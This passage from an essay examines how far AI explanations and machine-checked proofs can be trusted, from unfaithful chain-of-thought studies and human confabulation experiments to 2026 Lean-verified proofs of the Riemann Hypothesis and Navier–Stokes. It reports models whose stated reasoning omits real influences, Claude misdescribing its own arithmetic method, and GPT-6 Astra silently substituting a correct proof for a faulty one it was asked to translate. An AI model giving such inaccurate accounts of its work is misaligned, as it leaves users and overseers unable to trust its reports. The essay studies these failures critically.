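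Readers also misjudge which parts of a model's working mattered. In 2025, Mosh Levy, Zohar Elyoseph and Yoav Goldberg removed steps from a model's working, measured how later steps changed, and asked people to identify which earlier step had influenced a later one. People were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They apparently read the working like a person's argument, in which a step usually depends on the ones that logically support it. ELIZA's users made a similar mistake with a much simpler program, but a modern model's working is far more convincing, and part of it may well be accurate.

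### People's explanations of themselves

People are often wrong about their own reasons too. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had chosen the face in front of them, sometimes mentioning features that only that face had.

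These experiments closely resemble the hint tests. In both, researchers introduce an influence, confirm that it changed the choice, and find that the explanation leaves it out. Nisbett and Wilson also argued that people's accounts of their reasons often match outsiders' guesses, which suggests that both groups rely on shared beliefs about what influences people. Song and her colleagues applied much the same comparison to language models. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who assumes that people can read off the causes of their own decisions.

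However, the failure rates do not show that people and models are equally unreliable in ordinary use, since researchers designed both kinds of experiment to produce errors. People also give reasons for purposes other than describing their thinking. A loan officer who says she refused Lucie because of Lucie's debt commits herself to treating similar applicants the same way. Her manager can hold her to that commitment, and if she finds she approved someone with more debt and the same income, she may have to change one of the decisions. When a language model writes the same sentence, nothing ensures that it will refuse the next applicant with that much debt.

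The model is easier to test than the officer, because the bank can run it again on the same file with the debt removed. If the model still refuses Lucie, the bank should doubt the explanation and look for another reason, although the debt may have been one of two reasons, each sufficient on its own. Nobody can repeat an officer's decision like this, because she would remember the first one. But banks have never had to depend entirely on an officer's account of her own thinking, since they write down lending criteria, keep records and let customers appeal. A bank that sends out a model's explanation without testing it is trusting that explanation more than it would trust one from its own staff.

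## Mathematical proofs that are certified but not understood

If a language model's proof is in a suitable formal language, mathematicians do not have to trust the model, because a separate program can check every step. In the autumn of 2026, such programs accepted several machine-made proofs that nobody had read in full, including one of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

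### Duede and Davey's argument

Before these proofs existed, Duede and Davey had asked what people could learn from proofs like them. They first imagine a network that gives only verdicts. Mathematicians have trained it to recognise graphs that can be coloured with four colours, and it has never made a mistake. They run it on the 1,834 graphs from Appel and Haken's proof, and it classifies all of them as colourable. The network's record gives the mathematicians strong inductive grounds for believing the four-colour theorem. But they do not know what algorithm it follows, so they cannot claim that it has done their reasoning for them. Duede and Davey conclude that the mathematicians would not know the theorem a priori, by reasoning alone, as Appel and Haken did.

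Sometimes people can solve this problem by checking the output themselves. In 2023 researchers used a language model to look for large cap sets, which are collections of points that avoid a certain pattern. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and a program the model wrote produced one with 512. Mathematicians could verify that the new set avoided the pattern, and so knew a priori that a cap set of that size exists.

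A proof may be far too long to check by hand. Duede and Davey argue that people can then gain a priori knowledge in another way:

1. The model stores its proof in a formal language, as a series of statements. Each must be an axiom or follow from earlier statements by an accepted rule.
2. People write a program that checks such a series as a mathematician would. They can say in principle, at any moment, which inference the program is checking and which rule it is applying.
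3. Because they understand the checker in this way, it does their reasoning for them, as Appel and Haken's program did. If it reports no errors, they have a priori grounds for believing that a correct proof exists.
4. If a correct proof exists, the theorem is true.
5. They can therefore know the theorem a priori, even if nobody can read the proof or follow the model that found it.

The model's opacity doesn't affect the argument because nobody relies on the model. Anyone who agrees with Tymoczko that trust in a computer always rests on experience will reject the third step, but would also have rejected it for Appel and Haken's proof.

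The argument depends on someone being able to check the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved part of another famous problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use, is mathematically sound. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. On Duede and Davey's account, outsiders had at best inductive grounds for believing the result.

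### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, a number is even if it equals r + r for some r. The proof starts with two even numbers, r + r and t + t, and has to name a number whose double is their sum. The obvious choice is r + t. The proof must then justify the equation

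(r + r) + (t + t) = (r + t) + (r + t)

by citing rules for rearranging sums that Mathlib has already derived from the axioms.

People rarely write out every step of a Lean proof. They use commands called tactics, which run programs that search for the missing steps, or they ask a language model to write the whole file. The tactics and the model don't need to be reliable, because a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every inference against fixed rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the kernel, an old-fashioned and completely literal program, with the statistical models whose work it checks. Programmers have also written separate versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

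Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof. Lean also lets people mark gaps in a proof with the word "sorry" and declare new axioms, so anyone checking a proof asks Lean to list the axioms it depends on. Most of modern mathematics needs only three, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection.

### What a checker leaves to people

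The kernel can check that a proof proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. The post uses two lines of Lean to define a statement with that name, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the definition, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

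People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous. If someone added the condition that c is smaller than a, the statement would be trivially true, since aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ. A model could prove it in a few lines, and Lean would certify a result called Fermat's Last Theorem that had almost nothing to do with the actual theorem.

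A specialist would notice either mistake at a glance, but some statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI systems wrote. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This inference is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but Duede and Davey's argument was supposed to make it unnecessary to infer anything from how a proof turned out.

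Their conclusion therefore needs the further condition that people read the formal statement and its definitions. A checker can give them a priori knowledge that the statement is true, but they have to read it to know whether it expresses the theorem they had in mind. No program can do that for them, as Collas (2026) also observes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

### Papers that do not match their certificates

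On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that its models had written, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. By 12 November it had retracted three papers because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. A checker would have caught such an error if it had affected a step in a formal proof.

Some papers came with Lean code that did not verify their main result. The Xena post counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebraic problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The post's author had no particular reason to expect the other files to fail, but nobody had yet reviewed them systematically.

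Even a complete formal proof of the right theorem may not support the paper that comes with it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with a smooth flow reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to put the result into Lean.

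*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and finds that they do not contain the same proof. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5.

The paper and the Lean proof both break the functions into waves and add up bounds on the waves, indexed by their frequency k. The paper uses four extra derivatives, which make the bounds shrink like (1 + |k|)⁻⁴, but another step in the lemma weakens this to (1 + |k|)⁻³. In two dimensions that is just enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses a fifth derivative, so its bounds shrink one power faster than the sum requires. It therefore establishes a weaker result than the paper claims and does not confirm the stronger one. The two differ more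 in how they handle the effect of pressure, where they prove different bounds by different arguments.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They use a simpler example to show why the paper still needs separate checking. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of the correct value, 1. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean accepted the supposed translation even though the original argument was wrong.

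They also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, because the general problem is harder than any that a computer can solve. Their argument covers all possible texts, so a person can still compare one paper with its code, as they did.

OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean certified only the one in code, which few people will read, and not the one in the paper. Similarly, Claude's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 did not describe the method it had used.

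### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to the other complex numbers except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

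*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes long extracts from the announcement in which Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps and "far outpaced" him near the end. Although a person was partly the author, he did not publish an account of the argument that others could read. He instead released 175,187 files of Lean code, totaling about 17 million lines.

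The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified that it met four criteria, which they took from the Xena post:

- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported file.
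- The code proves that statement and not another with the same name. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

The first criterion was unusually easy to meet. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. A mathematician can read this in a minute, though its meaning also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. The condition that s is not 1 is included because Lean has to assign the function some value there.

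*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks in detail. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, accepted it in 28 minutes on a large computer, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. Older versions of con-leche and a similar checker, con-ron, gave no verdict because they could not handle one kind of definition in the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, there is also a formal proof, assuming set theory, that neither con-leche nor con-ron can accept an invalid argument. That proof also needs checking, but it does address the worry that Lean's own logic contains a flaw.

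Alpöge had given the length of a written proof as 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated the figure. On 23 November he explained that the number was a joke and that he found large numbers funny. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him describing the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance among mathematicians, so a certificate from Lean is not enough.

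According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, the mathematician Ravi Vakil published a rival to Alpöge's proof at almost the same time, a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo. Vakil said that Masullo had written it without AI and that another mathematician had spent months examining it. Many experts preferred to wait before judging it, partly because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed. For the moment, mathematicians had more confidence in Alpöge's proof, which nobody could read, than in Masullo's, which they could in principle go through page by page.

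### Scepticism by machine

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman does not think this kind of confidence amounts to knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), written a week before Alpöge's release, he says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He says he does not know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

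Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives way only when compelled to. In his view, Lean mechanises the sceptic. But people also learn by being sceptical themselves. To test the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points, someone might try to picture a line that meets it in three. When she fails, she sees why the claim is true, which she would not learn from a kernel accepting it.

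The example shows that a certificate cannot replace understanding, but it does not show that belief in a certificate must rest on authority. Whether it does depends on who holds the belief. Someone who understands how the kernel works, has read the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, and runs the checker herself relies on no expert's judgement about this proof. She is in the position that Duede and Davey describe. Most other people, including most mathematicians, rely on what Sutherland and others report. They are like a physicist who accepts a theorem because mathematicians have reviewed it, except that with a powerful enough computer they could repeat the review in an afternoon.

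The reasons people gave for their confidence also fit Tymoczko's view rather well. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* explains that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This argument from reliability is based on experience of how programs fail. Duede and Davey could reply as they did about Appel and Haken's program, with the extra checkers in place of the tests. On either view, people have a strong justification for the theorem. A supporter of Durán's computational reliabilism would also be satisfied, since few programs have passed such varied tests.

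### Solving a problem and understanding it

Before Alpöge's release, interviewers asked mathematicians how they would feel about a verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that nobody could understand, which was then hypothetical. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises their answers.

Leo de Moura, who created Lean, thought that high confidence in such a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first. Researchers could then study it piece by piece. Jordan Ellenberg said that if no one could read a Lean proof of 20 billion tokens, he would not count it as a proof of the hypothesis.

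Ken Ono pointed out in the same interviews that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann Hypothesis. This supports de Moura's side, because a correct proof would turn their conditional results into theorems whether or not anyone could read the proof. Ellenberg's answer does not conflict with this, because he was talking about what a proof would do for him, and he could use the hypothesis as a premise and still lack what he wants from a proof.

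Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich both distinguished proving a result from understanding it. Tao said that solving a problem does not always bring a conceptually clear explanation, and that mathematicians still lack one for the four-colour theorem. Kontorovich said he does mathematics because he wants to understand, so if an AI gave him a huge proof, he would ask how it had solved the problem. He added that people need rigorous proofs because their intuitions can be wrong, but that confirming an understanding is different from having one.

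The Navier–Stokes paper had already shown that a proof in ordinary mathematical prose may not help much with understanding either. Mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct, but Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that it "doesn't teach us much" without serious rewriting (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Tao calls what is missing a penumbra, meaning the surrounding insight people gain while looking for a proof. They learn which approaches fail and which steps matter, and this shapes how they write. In a 2026 lecture he divided mathematical work into generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. He thought AI and Lean sped up the first two stages but could not do the other three alone.

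William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, so this standard predates deep learning. People have not always met it. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* quotes a remark that some papers have 20 authors, each of whom understands only their own part. But those authors can explain their parts to one another, whereas for much of the Riemann proof there was at first nobody to ask, except perhaps Claude.

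Some mathematicians ask AI systems to explain proofs. According to Superinteressante, Bryce Kerr starts on an AI-written paper by having a model explain the new ideas and the overall plan, rather than by reading it. He then tries to fill in the details himself. The physicist Adam Brown suggested in the interviews that AI systems may come to explain proofs better than people do. Experiments with other kinds of explanation have shown that a fluent explanation can mislead. Kerr, unlike Lucie, has some protection against this, because if he can complete the details, he has his own proof and no longer needs to trust the explanation.

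### Half a page and 76,000 lines

Some of the difficulty lies in how machine proofs are written. The papers that OpenAI released in October included a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis. Superinteressante reports that a few weeks later the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument into half a page. He had also complained that OpenAI's papers on the subject were so badly written that any journal would reject them.

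Letovsky proposes measuring how comprehensible a proof is partly by its length relative to a library of ideas that readers already know, which may help explain such a reduction. An expert can name a standard technique in three words where a machine writes out two pages. A proof that takes half a page for Radziwiłł's colleagues might therefore take 20 pages for a graduate student. Even so, the 49 pages had obscured an argument that a specialist could hold in mind. Nobody has yet shown that a trained network as a whole can be reduced in this way.

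This is one case, and probably a favourable one, because people report the proofs they manage to shorten. Radziwiłł also had to understand the argument before he could condense it. Machines have shown that a proof can be condensed without that understanding. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two shorter versions of the Riemann proof. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact version proves exactly the same statements and that six kernels accepted it.

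The code had shrunk from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days, so most of the original lines had nothing to do with the difficulty of the mathematics. At 50 lines to a page, the shorter version would still fill about 1,500 pages, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) stresses that shortening a proof does not by itself make it easy to understand.

By the end of November people could explain the outline. An online guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, RH atlas' *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and describes how they fit together:

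- A long arithmetical argument limits how far certain weighted sums over primes can exceed their expected values.
- A zero to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2 would push the sums above this limit, so there is no such zero.
- The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

The last two steps use methods that number theorists know well, and Lean has checked them separately, assuming the limit. The first step contains the new and difficult part. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with help from three AI systems. The second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses in classical language, but proves none of them outright.

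Daniel Litt pointed out in the interviews that people may fail to understand a proof because it is badly explained or because it is too complex to read in a lifetime. The quasi-Riemann paper was clearly badly explained, and the Riemann proof is starting to look badly explained too. Abhishek Saha told WIRED (*AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*) that mathematicians working together might get a readable version below 10,000 pages, perhaps below 1,000. But nobody will know how much of the difficulty is in the mathematics itself until someone proves Rubinstein's 13 hypotheses in a form people can follow.

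### Why few other fields have such a checker

Duede and Davey end by asking whether scientists outside mathematics could attach similar checkers to opaque models. Mathematics has several advantages that rarely occur together. The truth of a theorem follows from definitions and axioms, so a correct proof establishes it without further observation. Mathematicians agree on the rules of inference closely enough to write them into a small program. A proof also contains everything needed to check it, unlike most forecasts and diagnoses.

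Another advantage, which Collas emphasises, is that anyone can check a published proof without the AI company's permission, whereas scientists who want to test a company's claims about its models generally need access that the company can withdraw. This is true in principle, but a large proof can require more computing power than the person checking it has. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him access to a bigger machine.

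Programmers can come close to the mathematicians' position because they can sometimes prove that a program meets a formal specification. Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify software. The difficulty is the same as with Fermat's Last Theorem, since a specification may leave out something its writers cared about. Researchers in other fields can check outputs case by case. A laboratory can test one of AlphaFold's predictions, for instance, but the result is little evidence about the next protein.

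A bank, too, could use Lean to prove that SmartCredit, with its actual weights, returns 550 for Lucie's file. It might also be able to prove that a higher income never lowers anyone's score, which would be worth knowing. But no proof about SmartCredit's weights could show that Lucie would fail to repay a loan, because that depends on Lucie.
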